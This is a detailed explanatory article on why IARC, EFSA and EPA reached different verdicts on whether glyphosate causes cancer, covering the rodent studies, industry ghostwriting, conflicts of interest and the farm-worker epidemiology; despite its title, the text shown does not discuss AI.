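# Why IARC, EFSA and EPA disagreed on whether glyphosate causes cancer, and what the case warns of for AI risk assessment

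## What each body was asked and what it answered

Glyphosate is a weedkiller, probably the most heavily used in the world, and the active ingredient in Roundup and hundreds of other products. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer research arm of the World Health Organization, classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which reviews pesticides for the European Union, concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reached a similar conclusion to EFSA's. The three bodies had reviewed much of the same evidence, and each published its reasoning at length, so readers can see where they disagreed.

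### The substance and the products

Chemists first made glyphosate in 1950 as a possible drug. Nobody knew that it killed plants until chemists made it again and tested it in 1970, according to IARC's *Some Organophosphate Insecticides and Herbicides* (2017), the volume that holds the agency's full evaluation. The first glyphosate herbicides followed in 1974. Glyphosate works by blocking an enzyme that mammals do not have, as EPA's *Revised Glyphosate Issue Paper* (2017) explains, and it kills nearly every kind of plant. Farmers could not spray it on a growing crop without killing the crop until 1996, when seed companies began to sell crops engineered to survive it.

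EPA estimates that total US use of glyphosate grew from about 1.4 million pounds in 1974 to 40 million in 1995 and 280 to 290 million in 2014. Farms accounted for nine tenths of the 2014 total. World production reached about 720,000 tonnes in 2012. Some farmers also spray glyphosate on cereals and oilseeds shortly before harvest to dry the crops, and most people's exposure comes through food.

Hardly anyone outside a factory or a laboratory handles pure glyphosate. It dissolves only moderately well in water, so manufacturers turn it into a salt. They also add surfactants, soap-like agents that help the plant absorb it, the best known of which is polyethoxylated tallowamine (POEA). The mixture as sold is called a formulation. Recipes vary, and IARC cites a count of more than 750 glyphosate products on sale in the United States alone. The farmers in the epidemiological studies sprayed formulations,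 while nearly all the long-term feeding experiments in rats and mice used glyphosate by itself. A body assessing "glyphosate" therefore has to decide whether it means the chemical or the product.

### The three verdicts

Toxicologists distinguish hazard from risk, which everyday English treats as near synonyms. Hazard is an agent's capacity to cause harm under some conditions. Risk is the probability and size of the harm at the exposures that actually occur. Locking drain cleaner in a cupboard leaves the hazard unchanged but makes the risk small.

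IARC classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans (Group 2A)" at a meeting in Lyon on 3–10 March 2015 and announced the decision on 20 March. IARC rates three kinds of evidence separately before combining them: studies of people, experiments on animals, and mechanistic evidence, meaning work on cells, DNA and biochemistry that bears on how a substance might cause cancer. It rated the human evidence for glyphosate "limited", based on an association with non-Hodgkin lymphoma (NHL), a group of blood cancers. In IARC's usage, "limited" means that a causal interpretation is credible but that chance, bias or another exposure might still explain the association. It rated the animal evidence "sufficient" and found "strong" mechanistic evidence for genotoxicity, which is damage to DNA or chromosomes, and for oxidative stress, which is damage by reactive oxygen compounds.

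EFSA approved its verdict on 30 October 2015 and announced it on 12 November. Its *Conclusion on the peer review of the pesticide risk assessment* (2015) called glyphosate "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans" and found no grounds for listing it as a carcinogen under the EU's regulation on the classification, labelling and packaging of chemicals (the CLP Regulation). All but one of the experts in the review agreed. IARC also uses the word "hazard" for what it classifies. EFSA reached its verdict by what it calls a weight-of-evidence approach, a term that covers any method of combining evidence streams into one conclusion, whether by fixed rule or by judgement. EFSA's *Glyphosate*, a summary for lay readers, describes the method as looking for consistencies and inconsistencies across all the studies and weighing each result by its reliability and relevance.

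EPA took longer to settle on an answer, and it had changed its mind about glyphosate before. By its own account, its reviewers put the chemical in Group C, "possible human carcinogen", in 1985 because of kidney tumours in male mice. A year later an outside panel found the tumour data equivocal, advised Group D, "not classifiable", and told the agency to obtain more animal studies. After two new rat studies, EPA moved glyphosate to Group E, "evidence of non-carcinogenicity for humans", in 1991.

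The current wording dates from September 2015, when an internal EPA committee classified glyphosate as "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". EPA's *Glyphosate Issue Paper* (2016) submitted the case for outside review on 12 September 2016, and the revised paper of December 2017 still labelled its conclusions "proposed". The draft human health risk assessment that EPA announced that month used the committee's exact phrase. EPA (2019), a reply to public comments, used essentially the same wording and added that the conclusion was consistent with those of other countries' regulators.

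### Who did the work, and what followed in law

IARC assesses how strong the evidence is that an agent can cause cancer. It does not estimate how many cancers result or recommend a safe level of exposure. For the March 2015 meeting, it invited 17 experts from 11 countries, who assessed glyphosate and four other pesticides. *IARC Monograph Evaluation of Glyphosate*, a poster by Guyton, Loomis and colleagues on the agency's staff, explains that only members of the Working Group write the reviews and take part in the evaluations. Scientists who know the subject but have a conflicting interest may attend as invited specialists, and representatives of health agencies and other observers may also attend, but none of them may draft text or take part in the evaluations. IARC opened the process in March 2014 with a call for data and experts, and published the participants' names and declared interests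 two months before they met.

A Group 2A listing does not directly create any legal duty. Scientific American's *Widely Used Herbicide Linked to Cancer*, a *Nature* report from the week after the announcement, noted that IARC lets regulators decide what to do. Some governments and courts have attached their own consequences to IARC's categories, but IARC does not control those.

EFSA's task was narrower and set by law. EU approval of a pesticide's active substance expires, and manufacturers must apply to renew it. The applicants for glyphosate were 24 companies, organised as the European Glyphosate Task Force and represented by Monsanto Europe. One member state, the rapporteur, makes the initial assessment. For glyphosate this was Germany, whose Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) handled the health questions. EFSA received the German draft in December 2013, circulated it to the other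 member states and the applicants, opened it to public comment, and convened experts from national authorities to discuss the disputed points. They had to decide whether glyphosate could be expected to meet the conditions for approval in EU pesticide law. The assessment covered cancer along with residues in food, groundwater, birds and bees.

The experts in this review held their main meeting on glyphosate's toxicity in February 2015, a month before IARC's group met in Lyon. After IARC announced its verdict, the European Commission sent EFSA a second mandate, dated 30 April 2015, to take the finding into account. EFSA asked Germany to assess IARC's monograph, and the experts reconvened by teleconference in September, with IARC among the observers. IARC's evaluation therefore entered the European process as an objection to an assessment that was already well advanced, and Germany, which had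 drafted that assessment, was the first to judge the objection. This does not make Germany's judgement wrong, and every other member state could comment on it.

EFSA's conclusion is legally advisory. The Commission decides whether the active substance stays on the approved list, and each member state then decides which products can be sold on its territory. But a hazard classification alone could have taken glyphosate off the European market, because the EU's 2009 pesticide regulation bars approval of substances in the top two cancer categories unless human exposure is negligible. The official classification comes from a separate procedure under the CLP Regulation, and EFSA pointed out that views expressed in a pesticide review are not formal proposals in that procedure.

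In the United States, EPA's Office of Pesticide Programs assessed glyphosate. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) requires EPA to review every registered pesticide at least once every 15 years, and the office began its review of glyphosate in 2009. Its staff wrote the cancer assessment and then submitted it to the Scientific Advisory Panel, a standing group of outside scientists whom EPA consults under FIFRA but whose advice is not binding. The panel debated the assessment for four days in December 2016 and reported in March 2017 (FIFRA Scientific Advisory Panel, 2017). The staff had asked the panel only about the active ingredient and left formulations to a later research programme.

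EPA uses the cancer classification as one input to a broader assessment of people's exposure in food, at home and at work. Under FIFRA, the agency must decide whether a pesticide causes unreasonable adverse effects when used as directed, and it can weigh benefits against those effects. It controls exposure mainly through the label, which federal law requires users to follow. A finding that glyphosate was likely to cause cancer would not have automatically ended its registration, though it might have in Europe. EPA would have estimated the size of the risk and considered whether label changes could reduce it.

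### The scales

Each body classified glyphosate on a different scale. IARC's groups below are taken from Scientific American, and the European categories from the CLP Regulation. EPA's descriptors come from its 2005 guidelines, as listed in *EPA States That Glyphosate Does Not Cause Cancer*, a page by the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group. The rows match only roughly, since each body has its own rules for assigning a category.

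| IARC | EU (CLP Regulation) | EPA (2005 guidelines) |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1: carcinogenic to humans | Category 1A: known human carcinogen | Carcinogenic to humans |
| Group 2A: probably carcinogenic to humans (**glyphosate**) | Category 1B: presumed human carcinogen | Likely to be carcinogenic to humans |
| Group 2B: possibly carcinogenic to humans | Category 2: suspected human carcinogen | Suggestive evidence of carcinogenic potential |
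| Group 3: not classifiable | No classification (**glyphosate**, in EFSA's view) | Inadequate information to assess carcinogenic potential |
| Group 4: probably not carcinogenic to humans | No separate category | Not likely to be carcinogenic to humans (**glyphosate**) |

EPA's descriptors classify the evidence that a chemical causes cancer. ACSH describes them as running in order of decreasing risk, which is a common misreading of such scales. A chemical with "inadequate information" may be harmless or deadly. IARC's groups also classify evidence. Group 2A includes glyphosate, the occupational exposures of barbers and the fumes from high-temperature frying, but this doesn't mean that a day's exposure to each is equally dangerous. IARC (2015) explains that the chance of developing a cancer depends on the type and extent of exposure and on how strong the agent's effect is.

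The European column has no category at the bottom for chemicals judged unlikely to cause cancer, so a chemical that has passed many tests and one that nobody has tested both go unclassified. EFSA therefore went further than the legal scale when it called glyphosate "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard", because it was claiming positive grounds for reassurance. EPA has a category for that claim and used it. On paper, the two regulators' conclusions are close, and IARC's is three rows above EPA's.

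### Three explanations to test

The proposed explanations for the disagreement reduce to three. The bodies may have read different studies, weighed the same studies differently, or answered different questions. Each explanation makes a prediction that can be checked against the documents.

EFSA and IARC both point to differences in the studies they used to explain their disagreement. EFSA's *Glyphosate*, the press release of 12 November 2015, cites evidence that IARC had not assessed as one reason for the opposite conclusion. IARC replies that regulators rely on industry data that is not public, which IARC's rules exclude. If access to studies is the main cause of the disagreement, the bodies should agree about the experiments they all read.

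If the bodies disagreed mainly because they weighted the evidence differently, they should disagree even when looking at the same tumour counts. EFSA reports such disagreements over the statistical analysis of the animal experiments and the use of historical controls, which are tumour rates in untreated animals from earlier studies.

The claim that the bodies answered different questions has two versions, which people often confuse. The first is that IARC assessed hazard and the regulators assessed risk, so both verdicts could be true. But EFSA also used the word "hazard", which counts against this version. The second is that IARC judged glyphosate together with its formulations, while the regulators judged only the active substance. EFSA told lay readers that this difference "mainly explains" how it and IARC weighed the data. IARC disagrees. Its "sufficient" rating of the animal evidence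 rests on experiments with pure glyphosate, and it rated the evidence of genotoxicity "strong" for both the pure substance and the formulations. If EFSA is right, most of the disagreement should disappear when the comparison is limited to tests of pure glyphosate.

These hypotheses overlap, and more than one can be true. A study that IARC never saw could have changed its verdict only if the Working Group would have given it weight. Comparing how the bodies judged the experiments they all read is therefore the best way to distinguish the effect of missing data from a difference in judgement.

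## Which studies each body read, and who had written them

To test whether a chemical causes cancer, toxicologists usually feed it to rats or mice for most of the animals' lives and then examine their organs for tumours. Most countries require such tests before registering a pesticide. The manufacturer pays for them and sends the reports to the regulator, usually without publishing them. EFSA and BfR staff who compared the EU and IARC assessments found only one published study of whether glyphosate by itself causes cancer in rats (Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, 2017, *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*). IARC and the regulators therefore both relied mainly on studies that manufacturers had commissioned, but they differed in how many they saw and in how much detail.

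### The admission rules

IARC's written rules, called the Preamble, allow its panels to use public government reports and papers that a journal has published or accepted. A panel can use a company's study if a journal has published it in enough detail or a regulator has published a summary of it. Most of the rodent studies of glyphosate reached IARC through such summaries. The panel used EPA documents from 1985 to 1991 and a 2006 report by the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR), a United Nations expert group that assesses pesticides in food.

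IARC (2018), a briefing note by the agency's director for its governing bodies, defends the rule by arguing that outsiders must be able to check a verdict without trusting the people who reached it. The drawback is that IARC sees a company's study only after a regulator has described it in public, and only in as much detail as the regulator chose to give. According to Tarazona and colleagues, the summaries IARC used were more than a decade older than its 2015 monograph, and manufacturers had submitted newer studies elsewhere in that time.

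EFSA worked from the original study reports. EU law requires applicants to submit a full set of tests that follow international guidelines and good laboratory practice, a record-keeping system that lets inspectors trace how a laboratory got its results. The assessors also reviewed the previous ten years of scientific papers and material from a public consultation. Outsiders could read Germany's detailed summaries of the company studies but not the full reports. The Ecologist's *EFSA and EU member states vs. WHO on glyphosate as carcinogen*, an article by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that EFSA declined in 2015 to release the raw data from the disputed studies. EFSA argued that it had already published about as much as a journal article would contain. The EU has since changed its law on publishing such studies.

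EPA also has the right to see confidential studies in full, but its files were incomplete. After its internal committee had classified glyphosate in September 2015, EPA staff compared their list of studies with those of IARC, JMPR and EFSA, found relevant studies that the agency had never received, and had to ask the companies for them. Such gaps can arise because several manufacturers make glyphosate, each sponsors its own tests, and a company that has submitted a study in Europe may not have submitted it to EPA.

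Whether a study was published is a poor guide to its quality. One of the few published animal studies of a glyphosate product used ten rats of each sex per group, which IARC's panel and EFSA both considered inadequate. EPA concluded that two of the unpublished studies, from 1973 and 1974, were probably falsified.

### The rodent studies, one by one

Christopher Portier, an American biostatistician whose part in the dispute is described below, compiled the fullest public inventory of the animal studies in *A comprehensive analysis of the animal carcinogenicity data for glyphosate* (2020). He identified 21 long-term studies, 13 in rats and 8 in mice, and judged 13 of the 21 good enough to reanalyse. For several, he had full laboratory reports that became available after a court decision.

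The table compares Portier's choices with those of IARC and the EU. It leaves out a few studies that he excluded and that only he lists. IARC identifies most of the company studies by date or source and does not name the scientists who ran them, so the table matches the studies by year, strain and dose.

| Study | IARC | EU | Portier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mice** | | | |
| Knezevich and Hogan, 1983 | Counted | Used | Reanalysed |
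| Atkinson, 1993 | Counted | Used | Reanalysed |
| Sugimoto, 1997 | Set aside | Used | Reanalysed |
| Takahashi, 1999 | Not listed | Not listed | Reanalysed in part |
| Kumar, 2001 | Set aside | Rejected | Reanalysed |
| Wood, 2009 | Set aside | Used | Reanalysed |
| **Rats** | | | |
| Lankas, 1981 | Counted | Used | Reanalysed |
| Stout and Ruecker, 1990 | Counted | Used | Reanalysed |
| Atkinson, 1993 | Counted | Used | Reanalysed |
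| Suresh, 1996 | Set aside | Used | Reanalysed |
| One-year study in Wistar rats | Counted | Used | Not listed |
| Enomoto, 1997 | Set aside | Used | Reanalysed |
| Bhide, 1997 | Set aside | Rejected | Excluded |
| Chruscielska, 2000 (published) | Counted | Used | Excluded |
| Brammer, 2001 | Counted | Used | Reanalysed |
| Wood, 2009 | Set aside | Used | Reanalysed |
| **Total counted** | **8** (2 mouse, 6 rat) | **13** (4 mouse, 9 rat) | **13** (6 mouse, 7 rat) |

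IARC's total is sometimes given as seven, leaving out its one-year rat study, which was too short to be a proper lifetime test. EPA has put its total at 15 acceptable studies, including two from 1987, one in rats and one in mice, that tested material only 56% pure. Portier left both out because EPA had reported them as negative without publishing tumour counts that he could check.

All eight studies that IARC counted were also in the EU's set. The regulators had five more valid studies that IARC did not use, two in mice and three in rats, and EFSA's claim to have had more evidence rests on these five. They cannot explain why the bodies disagreed about the eight they shared. IARC based its "sufficient" rating on tumours in those eight, and the regulators looked at the same tumours and were not persuaded.

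IARC also does not generally reach a harsher verdict than the EU from its smaller set of studies. Tarazona and colleagues compared the classifications of 53 pesticides that both IARC and the EU had assessed. About half were equivalent, the EU was stricter on 14, and IARC was stricter on 11. But eight of those 11 came from recent IARC monographs, so the two systems may have been diverging by the time of the glyphosate decision. Some of the differences may also disappear when one body reassesses a pesticide with newer data.

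*Glyphosate and Glyphosate-Based Herbicides Cancer Hazard Assessment Protocol* (Lunn, Cuomo and colleagues, 2026), the plan for a new review at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, reports that earlier reviewers disagreed on which animal studies to include. Their reasons for excluding studies included poor reporting, suspected bias and insensitivity. The EU, for example, rejected the 2001 mouse study because a virus had probably infected the colony, while IARC set it aside for lack of detail and Portier reanalysed it.

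### Why IARC set aside the Greim review

IARC had a chance to use the newer studies. Early in 2015, Greim, Saltmiras, Mostert and Strupp, one of them a Monsanto scientist, published a review in *Critical Reviews in Toxicology* of 14 long-term studies, nine in rats and five in mice. They concluded that none gave evidence that glyphosate causes cancer. Seven of the studies had not appeared in the open literature before. An online supplement reproduced the tumour counts from the original reports.

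The review was published, so the Preamble did not exclude it. The panel described each of the seven studies in the monograph but declined to evaluate them. The information IARC found missing included the statistical methods, the reasons for the choice of doses, data on weight gain and survival, details of how pathologists had examined the tissue, and evidence that the glyphosate had remained stable in the feed. If many animals in the top-dose group die early, for example, fewer live long enough to develop tumours, and a count of tumours alone can miss a real effect. Without data on body weight, a reader cannot tell whether the top dose was so toxic that it distorted the result, or too low to test the chemical properly.

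The panel did not apply this standard evenly. It counted the 1981 rat study although the EPA documents gave no information on body weight or survival. It also counted the published drinking-water study from 2000, while noting that the paper gave little detail on the dosing, the tissue examination or the tumour counts. The difference is defensible because a government agency had examined the 1981 study, and the Greim review was partly the work of a company with a stake in the result. But the panel's stated reason was missing information, and some of the studies it kept also lacked information. Lunn and colleagues treat the Greim tables as one of several usable secondary sources, and plan to check whether the public record on each study is detailed enough to judge it.

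The seven studies also may not have reassured the panel. Greim and colleagues reported no significant increase in tumours in the four rat studies, but they did report significant increases in two of the three mouse studies. Malignant lymphomas increased at the top dose in the 2001 study, and lymphoma and lung carcinoma showed rising trends in the 2009 study. The EU had grounds for discounting the 2001 result, but it accepted the 2009 study as valid. The panel had already read the older mouse studies as positive, so it might well have taken the newer ones as support.

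IARC excluded more material from its review of DNA damage. A 2013 paper by Kier and Kirkland summarised published work on whether glyphosate damages genes, and its supplement contained conclusions and data tables from 66 unpublished regulatory studies. The panel could not obtain the underlying reports, decided that the supplement did not meet the Preamble's test, and excluded both the paper and the supplement. The regulators gave such studies considerable weight, so access to data more plausibly explains the disagreement over genotoxicity than the one over rodent tumours.

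### The substance or the product

IARC defined the agent as glyphosate together with the products that contain it. It had little choice when assessing human studies, because epidemiologists can ask farmers whether they used a glyphosate weedkiller but can rarely find out what else was in the tank. In the EU, the joint review covers the active substance, and member states assess each product according to its composition.

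Tarazona and colleagues argue that the division protects people better. If a surfactant causes the harm, regulators should restrict the surfactant, and a verdict on "glyphosate" would lead them to restrict the wrong chemical. Germany had already restricted the surfactant POEA after concluding that it accounted for much of the toxicity of some glyphosate products. Corporate Europe Observatory replies that the second half of the system scarcely works. Member states would have to pay for long-term tests on each product, and the group says they do not. The Ecologist quotes the experts in EFSA's own review, who wanted more information on the long-term toxicity and carcinogenicity of formulations. Manufacturers do not disclose their full recipes, so outside researchers struggle to work out which ingredient caused an effect.

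How much this difference in scope can explain depends on the kind of evidence. The human studies all involved exposure to products, and both bodies read the same ones. Only two published animal studies tested a formulation over a long period. In one, Indian researchers painted a product containing about 41% glyphosate and 15% POEA on the skin of male mice, 20 per group, for 32 weeks, sometimes with a known carcinogen. They recorded wart-like growths but did not examine them under a microscope. In the other, Séralini and colleagues gave small groups of rats a Roundup product in drinking water for two years. The journal that published the paper retracted it, and another journal later republished it. IARC and EFSA both judged the two studies inadequate, so neither study contributed to IARC's "sufficient" rating.

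The difference in scope could matter most for the tests for DNA damage. Many of the published tests used formulations, and EFSA's experts acknowledged that some had given positive results. But IARC also rated the evidence that pure glyphosate damages DNA as strong, so scope cannot explain the whole disagreement even for these tests. EFSA's statement that the difference in scope "mainly explains" the two verdicts is hard to reconcile with the animal studies that IARC counted.

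### Monsanto's hand in the literature

In early 2017, a US court hearing claims by cancer patients against Monsanto began to release company emails and drafts. Documents like these can show who selected the evidence, who wrote the text and what the writers hoped to achieve, but whether glyphosate causes cancer has to be judged from tumour counts and the health of people who used it. The record is also uneven, because nobody has searched every participant's files with equal care. Plaintiffs' lawyers obtained Monsanto's correspondence, while Monsanto's lawyers obtained drafts and testimony from people connected with IARC.

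In March 2015 *Forbes* published an article attacking IARC under the name of an outside contributor. In 2017 the *New York Times* reported that Monsanto had ghostwritten it, and *Forbes* then removed the article and ended its relationship with the contributor. The article was commentary, and no assessment depended on it. Monsanto's involvement in scientific papers matters more to the assessments.

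One of the released documents is a confidential draft of *Systematic review and meta-analysis of glyphosate exposure and risk of lymphohematopoietic cancers*, which pools studies of people. It carries marginal comments by William Heydens, a Monsanto toxicologist. He disliked one sentence because it implied that other agencies had also classified glyphosate badly, "when in fact IARC stands alone". He also objected to wording that, in his view, implied that glyphosate had caused the tumours in rodents, and he asked a colleague about adding an EPA citation. His comments on the opening pages concern wording and emphasis, not the calculations. The abstract reports a weak association between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, which it attributes to possible bias and confounding. Readers can recalculate the pooled figure from the cited studies without trusting the paper's writers or Heydens, but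 those who rely on the abstract's interpretation do need that trust and would want to know that the company had commented on it.

After IARC's verdict, Monsanto also hired the consulting firm Intertek to convene an expert panel. The panel published its papers in 2016 in *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*, which had also published the Greim review. It criticised IARC for leaving that review out of its evaluation. The journal later issued an expression of concern because the papers had not fully disclosed Monsanto's involvement.

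The most influential of the contested papers is an older one, a long review that Williams, Kroes and Munro published in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* in 2000. It concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to people under its expected conditions of use. In a 2015 email that came out in the litigation, Heydens discussed having Monsanto staff write a new paper for outside scientists to edit and sign, and recalled that the company had handled the 2000 review this way. The journal retracted the review in late 2025. Its editor cited evidence of undisclosed company authorship and the review's reliance on unpublished Monsanto studies for its conclusions about cancer.

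The retraction affects the official assessments less than its publicity suggested. The review reported no new animal experiments, and EFSA drew its conclusions on rodents from the original laboratory reports, so the retraction does not change the table above. Nor does it affect any study that EPA assessed from the original report. The review's influence would have been less direct. For 25 years scientists and officials could cite an apparently independent review that found glyphosate safe, and this may have made them less inclined to re-examine weak signs of harm, though nobody can measure that effect well.

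### The charge that BfR copied

BfR prepared Germany's draft assessment, which the rest of the EU review built on. The Ecologist reported in 2015 that BfR had disclosed using the companies' own summaries of their studies, adding comments where it saw fit, because the applicants had sent so many. In 2017 newspapers and campaign groups accused BfR of copying long passages without making their origin clear. A study commissioned by members of the European Parliament and published in January 2019 compared the texts and concluded that BfR had taken much of its discussion of the published health literature from the applicants' dossier, including a passage describing how the assessors had evaluated that literature.

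BfR rejected the accusation of plagiarism. It said that authorities in European approval procedures customarily incorporate text from an application once they have checked it, and that it had reached its own conclusions. Reusing text is reasonable for descriptions of experiments, since rewording a company's report that it fed four groups of 50 rats adds nothing. The case for reuse is weaker for judgements, such as whether a university study was reliable enough to count, because a reader who sees identical wording cannot tell whether the assessor examined the question independently of the applicant.

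Copied judgements can still be correct. IARC's panel, which did not depend on the applicants' dossier, also dismissed the Indian skin-painting study and the Séralini study. BfR also answered IARC's monograph in a separate addendum, and its arguments about statistics and control animals can be tested against the tumour data, regardless of how the agency wrote its earlier chapters. The copying casts most doubt on the claim that the EU review gave an independent second opinion on the published literature.

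### Christopher Portier's two roles

Critics of IARC have focused on Portier. He chaired the advisory group that met in April 2014 to propose subjects for future monographs, attended the glyphosate meeting in March 2015, campaigned for IARC's conclusion afterwards, and worked for lawyers suing Monsanto. Genetic Literacy Project, a website sharply critical of IARC, cites an October 2017 report in the London *Times* that he had received $160,000 from law firms bringing claims for cancer patients. According to the same account, he did not declare this interest in a letter urging the European Commission to accept IARC's classification.

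Portier worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. According to its records, IARC treated this as a conflict of interest, published it two months before the meeting, and admitted him only as an invited specialist. He could read the drafts and speak, but had no part in the writing or the evaluation. IARC adds that the advisory group had 21 members from 13 countries and recommended more than 80 agents, including glyphosate. IARC's staff made the final choice of the five pesticides for the meeting. Genetic Literacy Project also repeats a claim that IARC concealed Portier's link to the campaign group, but Corporate Europe Observatory had discussed that link in a 2015 article, as the reason he could not join the panel.

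IARC says it knew of no contract between Portier and glyphosate litigators at the time of the meeting. In a letter to three members of the US Congress, IARC's director, Christopher Wild, added that he knew of no factual basis for the claim that Portier had unduly influenced the panel, and he disclaimed responsibility for anything Portier did afterwards (Wild 2018). IARC was defending itself, but Monsanto's own observer, who had no obvious reason to flatter IARC, also said the meeting had followed IARC's rules. Le Monde found in the court documents that the observer, an academic, offered to help Monsanto formulate statements but did not want its public relations staff to cite him.

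Portier's later work for one side in the litigation is a better reason for caution about the papers he published afterwards, including his 2020 reanalysis, which found 37 significant tumour results in the 13 studies. But the reanalysis and the Greim review both published the tumour counts, so a statistician who distrusts either author can repeat the calculations, and can also check Portier's choices about which tests to run and which tumours to combine.

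### The edits to IARC's draft

In October 2017 Reuters reported that IARC had altered its draft chapter on animal studies before publication. The reporter, Kate Kelland, had compared the final text with a draft that Monsanto obtained through the US litigation. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's summary, she found ten changes, each of which deleted a conclusion favourable to glyphosate or replaced it with a neutral or unfavourable one. Reuters approached 16 members of the panel and reported that none would say who had made the changes or why.

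IARC replied five days later that most of the differences concerned the Greim review (IARC 2017). The draft had repeated the review's conclusions. At the meeting, panel members decided they could not verify those conclusions from the available information and revised the text. IARC says it keeps drafts confidential to protect panel members from outside pressure. Panel members did face such pressure. A few months after the meeting, according to Le Monde, every member from outside the United States had received a letter from Monsanto's law firm.

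The published monograph supports much of IARC's reply. It still describes the seven studies from the Greim review, five of which reportedly showed no significant increase in tumours, and gives the panel's reason for not evaluating each one. This suggests that the panel was not trying to hide reassuring results. But IARC's specific explanation covered only "most" of the differences. For the rest, it said only that drafts change during debate. Because IARC does not release its deliberations, outsiders cannot learn why the panel made those edits.

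Critics made a similar complaint about the panel's chairman, Aaron Blair. He knew of unpublished results from a large study of US farmers, but the panel could not consider them because its rules allowed only public evidence. In both cases, the critics' strongest point is that the panel left out evidence, and how much that mattered depends on what the results showed.

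## Human studies: farm workers and non-Hodgkin lymphoma

The unpublished results that Blair knew about came from the Agricultural Health Study (AHS), which has followed more than 50,000 licensed pesticide applicators in Iowa and North Carolina since the 1990s. Its researchers have found no overall link between glyphosate and NHL. Several older studies, in which researchers asked cancer patients what they had sprayed years before, did find a link. IARC and the regulators read both but disagreed about how much to trust the older studies.

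If glyphosate does cause NHL, the effect is probably modest. About 22 in every 100,000 American men develop the disease each year, according to Lunn and colleagues. Many estimates in this dispute are near a relative risk of 1.3, meaning that users developed NHL at 1.3 times the rate of non-users. For American men, that would be about 29 cases per 100,000 each year instead of 22. Small errors in classifying who used glyphosate can create or hide a difference of that size.

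### Asking patients what they had sprayed

In a case-control study, researchers recruit people who have a disease (cases) and similar people who do not (controls), and ask both groups about their past exposures. This is a practical way to study a rare disease because researchers don't have to wait for people to develop it. The result is an odds ratio, which is the odds of exposure among the cases divided by the odds among the controls. For a rare disease, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk.

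De Roos, Zahm and colleagues combined three such studies in 2003, covering men in Iowa, Minnesota, Kansas and Nebraska who developed NHL between 1979 and 1986. Of the 650 patients with complete data, 36 had used glyphosate, compared with 61 of the 1,933 controls. The odds of having used it were therefore 36/614 for patients and 61/1,872 for controls, a ratio of 1.8. After adjusting for age, study site and dozens of other pesticides, the researchers got 2.1, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 4.0. The interval is roughly the range of values compatible with the data if chance is the only source of error. A second statistical model, which pulled each pesticide's estimate towards what earlier evidence suggested about it, gave 1.6 (0.9 to 2.8), so the excess was statistically significant only in the first model.

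IARC's panel combined this analysis with four other case-control studies and the first AHS results. The table gives the odds ratios for the five case-control studies, with 95% intervals in brackets, as reported in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Glyphosate-Based Herbicide Exposure* (Gagnier and O’Connor, 2026).

| Study | Cases / controls | Any use | Heavier use |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDuffie, 2001, Canada | 517 / 1,506 | 1.20 (0.83–1.74) | More than 2 days a year: 2.12 (1.20–3.73) |
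| Hardell, 2002, Sweden | 515 / 1,141 | 1.85 (0.55–6.20) | No separate figure |
| De Roos, 2003, US | 650 / 1,933 | 2.1 (1.1–4.0) | No separate figure |
| Eriksson, 2008, Sweden | 910 / 1,016 | 2.02 (1.10–3.71) | More than 10 days: 2.36 (1.04–5.37) |
| Orsi, 2009, France | 244 / 456 | 1.0 (0.5–2.2) | No separate figure |

Four of the five point estimates are above 1.0, but they are based on few people. Hardell's is based on eight glyphosate users among the cases and eight among the controls. Its cases also include patients with hairy cell leukaemia, which some researchers do not count as NHL.

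Recall bias is the usual objection to this design. Men with lymphoma have more reason than healthy men to search their memories for a possible cause. If they remember more of their spraying, or imagine some, glyphosate will look dangerous even if it is harmless. The Kansas researchers tested for this by asking pesticide suppliers about the purchases of 110 participants. The suppliers usually reported fewer purchases than the farmers did, but the gap did not differ consistently between cases and controls, according to *Exposure to glyphosate-based herbicides and risk for non-Hodgkin lymphoma* (Zhang, Rana and colleagues, 2019). A 1990 review by Blair and Zahm also found little evidence that patients and controls recalled herbicides differently. These checks weaken the objection, but a test on 110 people in one state can't exclude a bias large enough to raise the estimate from 1.0 to 1.3.

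### Following farmers forward

In a cohort study, researchers record what healthy people are exposed to, then track who falls ill. Because participants report their exposures before any diagnosis, the disease cannot influence what they remember. The US government's Agricultural Health Study (AHS) enrolled 57,311 pesticide applicators between 1993 and 1997 and has since used cancer registries to identify those who developed cancer.

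*Cancer Incidence among Glyphosate-Exposed Pesticide Applicators in the Agricultural Health Study* (De Roos, Blair and colleagues, 2004) reported the first results, after a median of 6.7 years of follow-up. Three quarters of the applicators had used glyphosate, and 92 had developed NHL. The relative risk for users was 1.1 (0.7 to 1.9). The fifth of users with the most days of spraying had no higher risk than the fifth with the fewest (0.9, 0.4 to 2.1). These were the only AHS results on glyphosate and NHL published when IARC met. They could not contradict the case-control studies, because with so few cases the interval for any use extends almost to a doubling of risk.

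The next report was much larger. Andreotti, Koutros and colleagues (2017), in *Glyphosate Use and Cancer Incidence in the Agricultural Health Study*, followed 54,251 applicators through 2012 in North Carolina and 2013 in Iowa, by which time 575 had developed NHL. The quarter of users with the heaviest exposure had a relative risk of 0.87 (0.64 to 1.20) compared with applicators who had never used glyphosate, and the risk did not rise with exposure. Rider (2018), in *Supplemental Expert Report of Jennifer R. Rider*, written for Monsanto's defence in the US litigation, argued that no serious assessment could discount the study's importance.

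Critics of the AHS focus on exposure misclassification, or putting people in the wrong exposure group. The applicators described their spraying when they enrolled, around the time glyphosate-resistant crops came on the market and glyphosate use began to rise sharply. The researchers interviewed them again about five years later, but 37% did not take part, so the researchers estimated those applicators' later pesticide use statistically. The applicators' memory was also imperfect. When 4,088 of them answered similar questions a year apart, 82% gave the same answer about whether they had ever used glyphosate, but only 52% gave the same answer about how many days a year they had handled it.

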